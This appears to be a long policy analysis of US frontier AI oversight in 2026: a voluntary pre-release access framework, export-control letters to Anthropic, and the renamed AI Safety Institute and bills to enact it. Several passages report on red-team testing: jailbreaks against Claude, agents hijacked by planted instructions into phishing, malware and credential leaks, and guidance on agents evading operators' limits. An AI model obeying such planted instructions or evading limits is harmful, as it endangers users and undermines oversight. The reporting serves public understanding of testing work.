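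The 30 days cover only the period before release to partners, so the wait before a public release could be longer. Participation is voluntary, and the order has no penalty for refusing. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warned clients of the law firm Skadden that a company that stays out might be less likely to win government contracts or a place among the trusted partners.

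Before the order, the renamed AI Safety Institute had continued some voluntary testing with developers. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, overlooks this testing when it describes the order as the first time the administration dealt directly with evaluating frontier models before deployment, though the description is fair for presidential orders.

To reassure the industry, the order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models is to be read as authorizing a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. This prevents agencies from using that section as a source of licensing power, but does not affect any powers they have under other laws. It is therefore narrower than a ban on licensing, as many summaries describe it, and the difference began to matter within ten days.

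### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners on Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it shut off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown that night. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter came from Commerce (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

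Press reports traced the letter to another American company, which had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and access their full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but it did not mention Fable 5. Four days later Commerce ended the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government adopted export control directive* (2026).

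Commerce often sends chip exporters private letters of this type, known as "is-informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) described the breadth of this one as unprecedented, because such letters usually concern particular customers. Mayer Brown also objected to the letter's legal basis. Commerce cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence, but that rule applies to specific countries, such as China and Russia, and the letter covered every foreigner.

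Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote access to software was not an export. In the letter, Commerce assumed it already had a power that a bill then before Congress would have granted. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued. The withdrawal of the directive made a court less likely to settle these questions.

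Just Security also reported speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, since the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. Commerce could have ended the speculation by explaining what danger it saw and whether other models posed it too. The secrecy makes the motive hard to assess, but the broad exemptions of 26 June suggest that officials cared more about controlling who used Mythos than about punishing Anthropic.

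Another developer announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. This matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6, whose release the administration had asked the company to restrict, as CNBC reported in July in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two unnamed sources told CNBC that the government had begun deciding who could use new models, which companies had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. Both accounts can be true in a narrow sense, because a company may feel compelled to follow even an informal request from a government that has just shut down a competitor's product.

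### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

The June order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days late. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it together. It lets companies that use AI to look for flaws avoid duplicating each other's scans, and a team of government and industry engineers decides which flaws to fix first. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported that officials would not name the participating companies but said they included open-source software partners and operators of critical infrastructure. Volunteers maintain much of the most widely used open-source software, and they often lack the time and money to secure it.

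Gold Eagle deals with the effects of powerful models but gives the government no access to the models themselves. Although it originated in an executive order, it also depends on Congress, because companies share information about flaws more readily when the law protects them for doing so. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that the main protections, in a 2015 statute, were authorized only until 30 September 2026.

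Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), at the law firm Latham & Watkins, calculated that the framework for access to models was due by 1 August. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but would not describe the contents, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials went through the framework on 4 August with invited companies, which agreed to it.

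Companies that were not invited didn't know what the framework contained. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) added that officials had encouraged developers to share models close to their final form, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that by 10 September OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, but the framework was still unpublished and nobody had to publish test results or disclose who was taking part.

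There is a reasonable case for classifying the benchmarks, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers, and developers who had seen a test could train their models to do misleadingly well or badly on it. The case for keeping the framework itself secret is weaker. The Next Web described it as unclassified, and although a small laboratory can ask the government about a particular model, it can't look up the rules while planning one.

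### The accord, the new term and the Force

The measures of autumn 2026 added little to the government's pre-release access. The accord of 29 September is a set of voluntary promises, like those of July 2023. It leaves the checking to the companies and their auditors and gives government testers no new role.

The order on the term "super intelligence" could matter later if Congress adopts a new definition, because any statute on access to frontier models would have to specify which models it covers. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend something firmer when it reports, around the start of February 2027, but it cannot itself compel a company to hand over a model.

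### The two designs compared

| | Reporting duty, 2023 | Access framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those above a published amount of training computation | Those the NSA's director designates for their cyber abilities |
| Risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence over events, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
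| What the government gets | Reports and test results | The model, for up to 30 days |
| Who runs it | Commerce, with test guidance from NIST | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with NIST consulted |
| What the public can see | Thresholds and the proposed rule, but not the companies' reports | The order, but not the benchmarks, thresholds or framework |

The 2026 framework has less legal force but gives the government more access when companies cooperate. Officials can test the model themselves instead of relying on a report of the tests the developer chose to run. Judging models by ability also fixes a weakness of the 2023 thresholds, which measured computation. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, and a developer may find ways to get the same ability with less of it. However, a company can calculate a model's computation in advance, while under the 2026 framework it needs the NSA to tell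 it whether the model is covered.

The larger loss is that the 2026 framework covers a narrower range of risks. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would have fallen under the 2023 duty if it was large enough, but it falls outside the 2026 framework regardless of its other capabilities. The public also has less information, though it did not have much before. Commerce treated the companies' reports as confidential business information, so in 2024 the public would have known the rules but not the results, and in 2026 it knows neither.

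The 2026 framework may also be easier to drop than the 2023 duty was, because ending a voluntary arrangement does not free anyone from a duty and so attracts less notice.

### Did the idea survive, or did the administration reinvent it?

On one reading, the 2023 idea of giving government access to models before release outlived the institutions meant to carry it out. Levi and colleagues make a version of this argument, describing the 2026 framework as a continuation of the voluntary commitments that Biden's White House collected, with the focus moved to cybersecurity. By then, developers had spent three years testing models before release and showing some of them to governments, which probably helps explain why officials could agree on a framework with the leading companies in 60 days. The 2023 duty also specifically covered test results on software vulnerabilities, so its drafters had foreseen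 the danger that Mythos made obvious.

The alternative is that a new administration arrived at a similar policy because it had little choice, given what the models could do. The timing favors this view. Trump issued no order on pre-release access for more than sixteen months, then signed one about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. So does the order's design. A revival of Biden's policy would probably have put Commerce in charge and covered biological weapons, but this order gave the work to security agencies and covered only the risk that had just appeared. In June, when Commerce wanted to compel a company, it used export law rather than the reporting duty its own lawyers had built under the Defense Production Act. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the old duty could only produce information and Commerce wanted to cut off access.

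The second reading better explains why the policy returned when it did and who runs it. The first explains some of the method, particularly the reliance on voluntary testing by companies already used to it. It is harder to say what would have happened without the 2023 measures. Anthropic might have held Mythos back anyway, and the NSA would still have taken an interest in a model that finds unknown software flaws.

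The gap between the two policies may also have left officials less prepared to assess the complaint that led to the June letter. If the reporting duty had still existed in 2026, Commerce would probably have received Anthropic's own test results on hacking before the complaint arrived. This might not have prevented the shutdown, since the complaint was about researchers getting around the safeguards, which a developer's earlier tests can miss. But officials would have had a list of developers, a set of questions and two years of answers to compare with the complaint. They could also have asked Anthropic about it through an existing channel before requiring a license for every foreigner in the world.

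## The US AI Safety Institute and its two renamings

When the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export control letter on 12 June 2026, the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had had an agreement to test Anthropic's models for almost two years. The center began as the AI Safety Institute. Three days before the letter, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Officials never abolished the institute, but they changed its name, its leaders and what it could say in public without needing a vote in Congress.

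### An office without a statute

The Commerce Department founded the institute inside NIST in November 2023, without a vote in Congress. Biden's executive order of that autumn doesn't mention the institute, but it gave NIST tasks such as writing guidance on red-teaming. The department set up the institute to do them under NIST's general powers to conduct research and develop voluntary standards. Because the order had not created the institute, revoking the order in January 2025 did not abolish it. But the department had designed the institute at its own discretion, so any later commerce secretary was free to reshape it.

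In February 2024 the department appointed Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped write Biden's order, as director. Elham Tabassi, who had led the work on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, became chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for his work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, joined that spring as head of AI safety. The institute gathered more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits into a consortium to advise it.

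Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in March 2024, in a spending law that cut NIST's budget overall. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July 2026 that the center had received $10 million for that fiscal year and each of the two before it. Inflation has therefore reduced the real value of its budget every year, while the number of models worth testing has grown.

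### The agreements and the first joint tests

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary. The institute could suggest improvements, but the announcement did not oblige either company to accept them or delay a release.

The institute carried out its first tests jointly with its British counterpart. The two institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. They gave each model tasks in biology, hacking and software development, then compared its scores with those of older models. o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges, and the best of the older models solved 14. The American testers also tried publicly known tricks, called jailbreaks,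 to make Claude answer requests that it should refuse, and in most cases they succeeded.

The two institutes published these results, including those unflattering to the developers. The reports had limits. Both came out a few weeks after the models did, the testers had only a short time with each model, and a difference of four challenges out of 40 is small. The institute did not judge whether either model was safe enough to release, and it could not have blocked the release of an unsafe one.

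The institute's focus on national security began under Biden, though later accounts sometimes treat it as a Trump-era change. His October 2024 national security memorandum made the institute the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested. In November the institute set up a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others, to study how AI might affect weapons and cyberattacks.

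### Four uncertain months

Kelly left in early February 2025. Days later Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation to an AI summit in Paris, a successor to the one at Bletchley Park. He told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The delegation included nobody from the institute, which had hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies in San Francisco less than three months earlier.

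Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. The AI Safety Institute had hired most of its staff within about the previous year, so a cut that large could have left it with almost no staff. NIST dismissed far fewer people, and the institute kept enough testers to continue.

In March, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten the agreement that members of the institute's consortium sign. The new version no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills NIST wanted from members. NIST instead asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias in models. The institute dropped "safety" from its name almost three months later.

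### The first renaming

Lutnick announced the change on 3 June in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. It is unclear which standards he meant, since the institute had written only voluntary guidance and had no power to regulate or censor anyone.

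The list of tasks in the same statement differs less from the institute's earlier work than Lutnick's criticism would suggest.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Evaluate and "enhance" American AI innovation while keeping it secure |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks, such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons |
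| Relations with companies | Voluntary testing agreements | Voluntary testing agreements; industry's main point of contact in government |
| Foreign models | No separate program | Assess adversaries' systems for flaws, hidden back doors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Build a network of similar institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and make American standards dominant |

The center was still responsible for testing American models for the most serious dangers. Individual rights disappeared from the list, and the center's international role changed from cooperating on safety to defending American companies. A week later, Craig Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director, told the agency's outside advisers that the center would remain inside NIST, according to the meeting slides (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*).

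OpenAI provided some evidence that the testers were still doing serious work. In September 2025 it disclosed that the center had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

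### What the AI Action Plan asked of the center

Seven weeks after the renaming, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump's January 2025 order had called for. The plan makes about 90 recommendations on speeding up innovation, building data centers and power supplies, and leading other countries in AI. Most name the agency that should carry them out. The plan isn't law and provides no funding, so an agency that ignored a recommendation would answer mainly to the White House.

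The plan gave the center, alone or with other agencies, a long list of tasks:

- test frontier models for national security risks, together with their developers and agencies that understand weapons and hacking
- study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions, and publish the results "as appropriate"
- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems when Americans use them in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy
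- build security tests with other agencies and research institutions, and keep them up to date
- help recruit leading AI researchers into government
- publish guidance for agencies that want to evaluate AI systems themselves, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year
- support research on how models work internally, how to control them and how to make them resist attack
- help add AI to the standards and plans that incident response teams use.

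The administration had revoked the executive order behind the institute, dropped "safety" from its name and left it out of the Paris summit. But six months after the inauguration, the administration was relying on the renamed office, which still had $10 million in funding, for much of its security agenda.

### The evaluations of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 the center published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1). It compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that the center had built with universities and other agencies. Private benchmarks are useful because developers can't have trained their models on the questions.

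| What the center compared | What it found |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model led on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less, on average over 13 benchmarks |
| Hijacking | Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work |
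| Jailbreaking | With a common technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, and the American models with 8 percent |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |

For the hijacking test, the center gave the agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and hid hostile instructions in the material they had to read. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The test is probably the most useful part of the evaluation, since few businesses choosing a model could run it themselves.

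The results on cost and political content depend more on the center's choices. The 35 percent saving concerns a single American model, so it doesn't show that American models are generally cheaper. A count of misleading narratives depends on who writes the list. The White House had also asked for this research, and Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. None of this makes the figures wrong, but the institute gave stronger evidence of its independence in 2024, when it published unwelcome findings about an American company.

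The center evaluated a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. News of the publication halt broke less than six weeks later.

### Burns, Fall and an acting director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the center. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. He was out of the job within days.

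Accounts of Burns's removal differ. According to a summary by MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, gives the Commerce Department's account that Burns was still being onboarded when the department decided to go in another direction and selected Chris Fall. According to an editor's note, the article originally said Burns would leave the center, wording that implies he had already joined it.

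Whether Burns had formally started matters less than who decided he should leave and why. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that he spent four days in the job, which could easily have overlapped with onboarding. The Commerce Department gave no reason for changing its mind. The Wall Street Journal's June article, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also reported that the White House asked Burns to resign and that some officials blamed the dispute with Anthropic. The Post's explanation seems the more likely one, although Burns's last employer was hardly a secret. Perhaps Commerce knew about it and didn't think it disqualified him, but the White House disagreed.

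Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned after three months. In Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April announcement, as Mitchell quoted it, presented him simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, NIST's director since 30 June, took over as acting head while running the rest of the agency. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, reported that it had not yet done so.

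### What the White House stopped

Several officials, including Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the halt applied to the center's model assessments and would last while agencies carried out the June order on access to frontier models. The center continued to test models and work with other agencies. In May, White House officials had already made it take down a notice saying it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

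AP reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, but two documents from October show that the halt was only partial.

One was a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI models, which the center wrote with the NSA and CISA. The practices cover AI agents that get around their operators' limits without being instructed to. They advise developers to watch for such behavior, shut it down, confirm it is contained before letting the agents resume work, and notify the government. ExecutiveGov reported that the practices draw on the center's experience running secure tests of frontier models, which supports the claim that testing continued. The document also carries out part of the Action Plan's task on incident response.

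The other was DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. The AI company Scale developed it under a February 2025 research agreement with the institute, and the government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale had run about 30 frontier models on the test. The best answered roughly 67 percent of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a dangerous use. So some findings from joint work on real models still reached the public, but a company released them.

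| Type of publication | Status after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The center's assessments of particular models | Stopped |
| The notice about Google, Microsoft and xAI | Taken down in May |
| The center's findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models | Stopped, according to Representative Ro Khanna |
| Guidance for developers | Continued |
| Benchmarks and results from a private partner | Continued |

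The halt was narrower than a general gag, but it ended the government's only public measurements of how capable and secure particular models were. The stated reason for the halt also became harder to accept over time. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for access to models, but three months later AP found no sign that the reports had resumed. Officials may consider running the framework part of carrying out the order, in which case the halt has no obvious end.

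Secrecy is easier to justify for reports on hacking than for the rest of this work. A report on whether a Chinese model repeats propaganda would hardly help an attacker, and the president's Action Plan had asked the center to study that question.

Rivalry inside the government partly explains what happened. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the June order had given a new group work that the center was already doing. They were annoyed with Cairncross, whose allies seemed to want more control over testing. A national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not the center.

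OpenAI argued for preserving the center's power and giving it more resources. Analysts told the newspaper that companies might worry about national security officials judging a model too risky and slowing its release. OpenAI may therefore have supported the center because a familiar civilian office looked easier to deal with, so its support doesn't prove that the center was a demanding tester.

### Questions from Congress

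Among senators whose letters are public, the first to object in writing was a Republican, Budd (2026) of North Carolina. On 26 June, he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He praised the NSA's expertise and supported the administration's security aims, but asked it to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help outside researchers and American companies. He also pointed to the center's DeepSeek evaluations, published before the halt, which showed how Chinese models compared with American ones and warned businesses about the Chinese models' security flaws.

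Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, made a similar argument in August. According to *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), the center had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026) asked for the specific reasons for removing Burns and Fall, taking down the documents on testing agreements, and blocking the assessments. He wrote that the White House had ousted both directors, although the Commerce Department said that Fall had resigned. He asked for answers by 1 September.

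Ten days earlier, five Democratic senators had written to the administration about a different problem. They asked how it decided to restrict access to new models, as MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported.

Khanna probably had little chance of getting a full answer. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees NIST, complained in *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026) that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint covers the whole department and comes from one side of a political dispute. As the House minority, Democrats can generally only ask for documents, but they will be able to issue subpoenas when they gain the committee majority in January 2027.

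### The second renaming and the pull toward the White House

The center took its third name in the autumn of 2026, after Trump's order of 29 September on the term "super intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page on the agency's AI work, uses the new term and was last modified on 30 September, the day after the order. By 12 October Reuters was calling the center CAISSI. The consortium that began with "AI Safety" in its name is now the SI Consortium. No statute names either body, so the changes did not need congressional approval.

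The second renaming seems to have followed from a government-wide change of vocabulary, whereas the first had come with a new list of tasks. The plan to change who runs the center mattered more than the new name. Reuters, citing The Information, wrote that the three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center.

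If that is right, the White House began helping to run the center, formally or informally, around April, when Burns was removed. Cairncross would have been one of the center's managers when he told it in June to stop publishing. The dates fit, but they come from an unnamed official and a second-hand report.

The informal reporting that two former officials described to AP in November may have been an early stage of the same plan.

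Supporters of the move have a reasonable case. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the center's leaders should be closer to the people making AI policy. A testing office gains little from its independence if officials forget to consult it, as the June security memo suggests they did. Supporters also hope the move will bring prominence and money.

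Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", because people who can test frontier models could easily earn more at a private company, FedScoop reported. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to establish the center in law, estimated that it would eventually need close to $100 million a year, ten times its current budget. Congress would have to provide the increase, and in November the center still had $10 million. Transformer estimates that the British institute has more than three times the center's staff and almost six times its funding, a smaller funding gap than in AP's figures.

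Critics told AP they fear that political officials could alter or soften the center's findings out of deference to the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, worried that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Nobody has produced evidence that an official changed a test result, but an outsider would have little chance of noticing if one did, because the center no longer publishes its assessments.

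More money would not resolve this concern, because a larger center could test more models and still tell the public nothing about them. The two sides are also partly discussing different jobs, both of which the center did until June 2026: advising the president, which requires his attention, and informing the public, which requires permission to publish.

### A score for each year

The grades below are judgments, with the reasons for each in a few words.

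| Year | Legal existence | Money and staff | Function | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Weak: a department's decision | None yet | None yet | Untested |
| 2024 | Weak: no statute, though a presidential memorandum gives it a role | Fair: $10 million and expert recruits | Good: tests models before release and publishes results | Fair: publishes unflattering findings, but depends on companies for access |
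| 2025 | Weak: renamed by press release | Fair, then weaker: same money, first director leaves | Good, but narrower: security testing and Chinese models | Reduced: political leaders set new themes |
| 2026 | Weak: renamed again | Weak: same money, no permanent director | Reduced: tests continue, but the center publishes no assessments | Weak: White House controls what it publishes and helps choose who leads it |

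The 2025 grade for function is the most open to dispute. It would be lower if graded by someone who thinks the institute should also have studied bias and individual rights, and might be higher than the 2024 grade if graded by someone who always wanted it to concentrate on weapons and hacking. The center never had the legal protection implied by AP's description of it as an independent division of the Commerce Department, and its staff could publish freely only as long as their superiors let them.

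The legal grade is the same in every row, so the lack of a statute can't explain why the center declined when it did. It still published a detailed evaluation in September 2025, with no more legal protection than before and under an administration that disliked its original name. The center declined more sharply in 2026, after Mythos had made model testing important enough for security officials to want control of it. Partisan hostility is probably why the center lost Burns. It explains the publication halt less well, since the halt also stopped reports that a Republican senator valued and that Trump's own plan had requested.

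Haste explains even less. By the time of the halt, the center was two and a half years old and had experienced testers, working relationships with the leading companies and a record of published results. But no rule required it to publish, and a statute would have protected publication only if Congress had written that duty into it.

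## Attempts to write the institute into law

Members of both parties tried in 2024 and again in 2026 to write the institute into law, which Congress has never done. The 2024 bills lapsed when that Congress ended. A House committee unanimously approved a new bill in June 2026. But in late November its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, was still hoping to get AI legislation through the House before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Bills that haven't become law by then lapse.

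### What a statute would add

A commerce secretary set up the office, so a later secretary could close it with a memo. If a statute required the secretary to run it, only Congress could abolish it. A statute can also define the office's mission, let it pay testers more than normal government salaries, and authorize spending on it.

Authorization is the least valuable of these because Congress still has to appropriate the money each year, and it has already funded the office without an authorization. The explanatory statement for the fiscal 2026 spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for the center. NIST could therefore have spent less than $10 million on the center without departing from the statement. An authorization would mainly give the center's supporters a higher number to cite when Congress writes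 the next spending law.

As drafted in June, Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the commerce secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. This would be the office's fourth name and would bring back the abbreviation CAISI. The director would have to arrange voluntary testing agreements with developers, assess American and foreign models, and publish standards and best practices. The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. The bill gives the director no regulatory power, and the center's statute would expire after five years.

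Much of what happened to the office in 2025 and 2026 could still have happened under this bill.

| What happened to the office | What H.R. 9363 would change |
|---|---|
| Commerce renamed it by press release in 2025 | The name would be in law, so only Congress could change it |
| Commerce dropped a new director within days in April 2026 | Very little: the secretary picks the director, who has no fixed term |
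| White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models | Very little: the director may publish assessments but doesn't have to |
| A national security memo overlooked it in June 2026 | The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy |
| The White House planned to move three of its officials | The center would stay in NIST, but its staff could still report elsewhere informally |
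| Its budget stayed at $10 million | The bill authorizes $20 million a year, if Congress appropriates it |

The bill's most important weakness is its publication clause, which lets the director decide whether to publish. A director whom the secretary can replace would find it hard to refuse a White House request to stay silent. Another clause forbids the center from publishing information that a company has given it unless the company consents, and bars any government from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. Companies would probably share more on these terms, but a developer might be able to block parts of a report on its own model. The bill doesn't specify whether results from the center's own tests would count as the company's information.

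Congress would at least get a yearly report on the center's budget, its staffing gaps and any new AI capabilities that matter for national security.

### Two bills and a letter in 2024

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the first bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in April 2024 with the Indiana Republican Todd Young and one more senator from each party. It would have authorized the AI Safety Institute at NIST, AI testing facilities, and cooperation with allied governments on standards.

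The committee approved the bill on 31 July with an amendment from its senior Republican, Ted Cruz of Texas. The amendment would have required the president to forbid agencies from promoting certain ideas, including that developers should design AI to prevent disparate impacts on protected groups. Democrats who wanted to protect the institute would have had to vote for a ban on policies the Biden administration supported.

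Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act followed in the House that September. It proposed a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", so House Republicans were already avoiding the word "safety" nine months before the Commerce Department dropped it. The House Science Committee approved the bill on 11 September. Hendrix (2024), in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, described the meeting as devoted to safe and trustworthy AI. Axios (2024) took the committee's votes as a sign that lawmakers wanted to act on AI that year.

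In October more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked congressional leaders to pass a bill on the institute before the end of the year. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, and Brad Carson's Americans for Responsible Innovation organized the request. Within a year of its creation, the institute had support from industry and civil society and sponsors from both parties.

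Neither bill reached a floor vote. The two chambers had different texts to reconcile, and some conservatives objected to the institute's association with Biden's policies. In November Republicans won the presidency and both chambers, which gave them little reason to make a Biden-era office permanent weeks before they took over. The annual defense act, to which Congress often attaches smaller bills, passed in December without the institute. A broad spending deal then collapsed after Musk and Trump attacked it, and Congress passed a much narrower one. Without floor votes, it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to opposition and how much to a lack of time.

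### The unanimous vote of June 2026

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills, including H.R. 9363, which passed by 29 votes to 0. The U.S. House of Representatives lists Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, among the bill's original sponsors. In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin presented the bill as supporting the cybersecurity aims of Trump's AI Action Plan. Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, welcomed the ten bills in her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026).

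The members agreed partly by postponing decisions on funding, the limit on experts and child safety. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient". He proposed an amendment raising it to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 experts. Babin wanted more money for the center too, but worried that setting the amount now could endanger the bill later. Foushee withdrew a proposal for child safety assessments.

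The committee accepted several additions by voice vote that would have the center develop standards for AI agents, support research on how models reach their results, and track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own.

The committee also voted 29 to 0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would write the National AI Research Resource into law. The committee had approved a bill of the same name in September 2024, during the first year of the resource's pilot. That bill did not become law, but the pilot continued because the National Science Foundation could run it without new legislation.

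### The Great American AI Act

Three weeks before the vote, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a 269-page discussion draft of a far more ambitious plan, the Great American AI Act. It would also have put the center into law, but with $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The stand-alone bill authorizes a fifth as much per year.

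The draft would have given the center a much bigger job. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes it as the overseer of new duties for AI companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a frontier model. Those companies would have to:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model helps kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage
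- disclose the risks they assessed, and the results, before releasing a model
- let licensed independent auditors check their compliance every six months.

Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day. In exchange, federal law would preempt, or override, state laws on how companies develop AI models. The preemption and the transparency and auditing duties would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

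If filed as one bill, the draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the drafters split it by subject so that each committee could handle its own part. As a result, the center got its own bill, separate from the duties on companies. But in September Obernolte said he might recombine the pieces for a December vote, and he called the process "frustratingly slow".

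### FRONTIER and Trahan's rewrite

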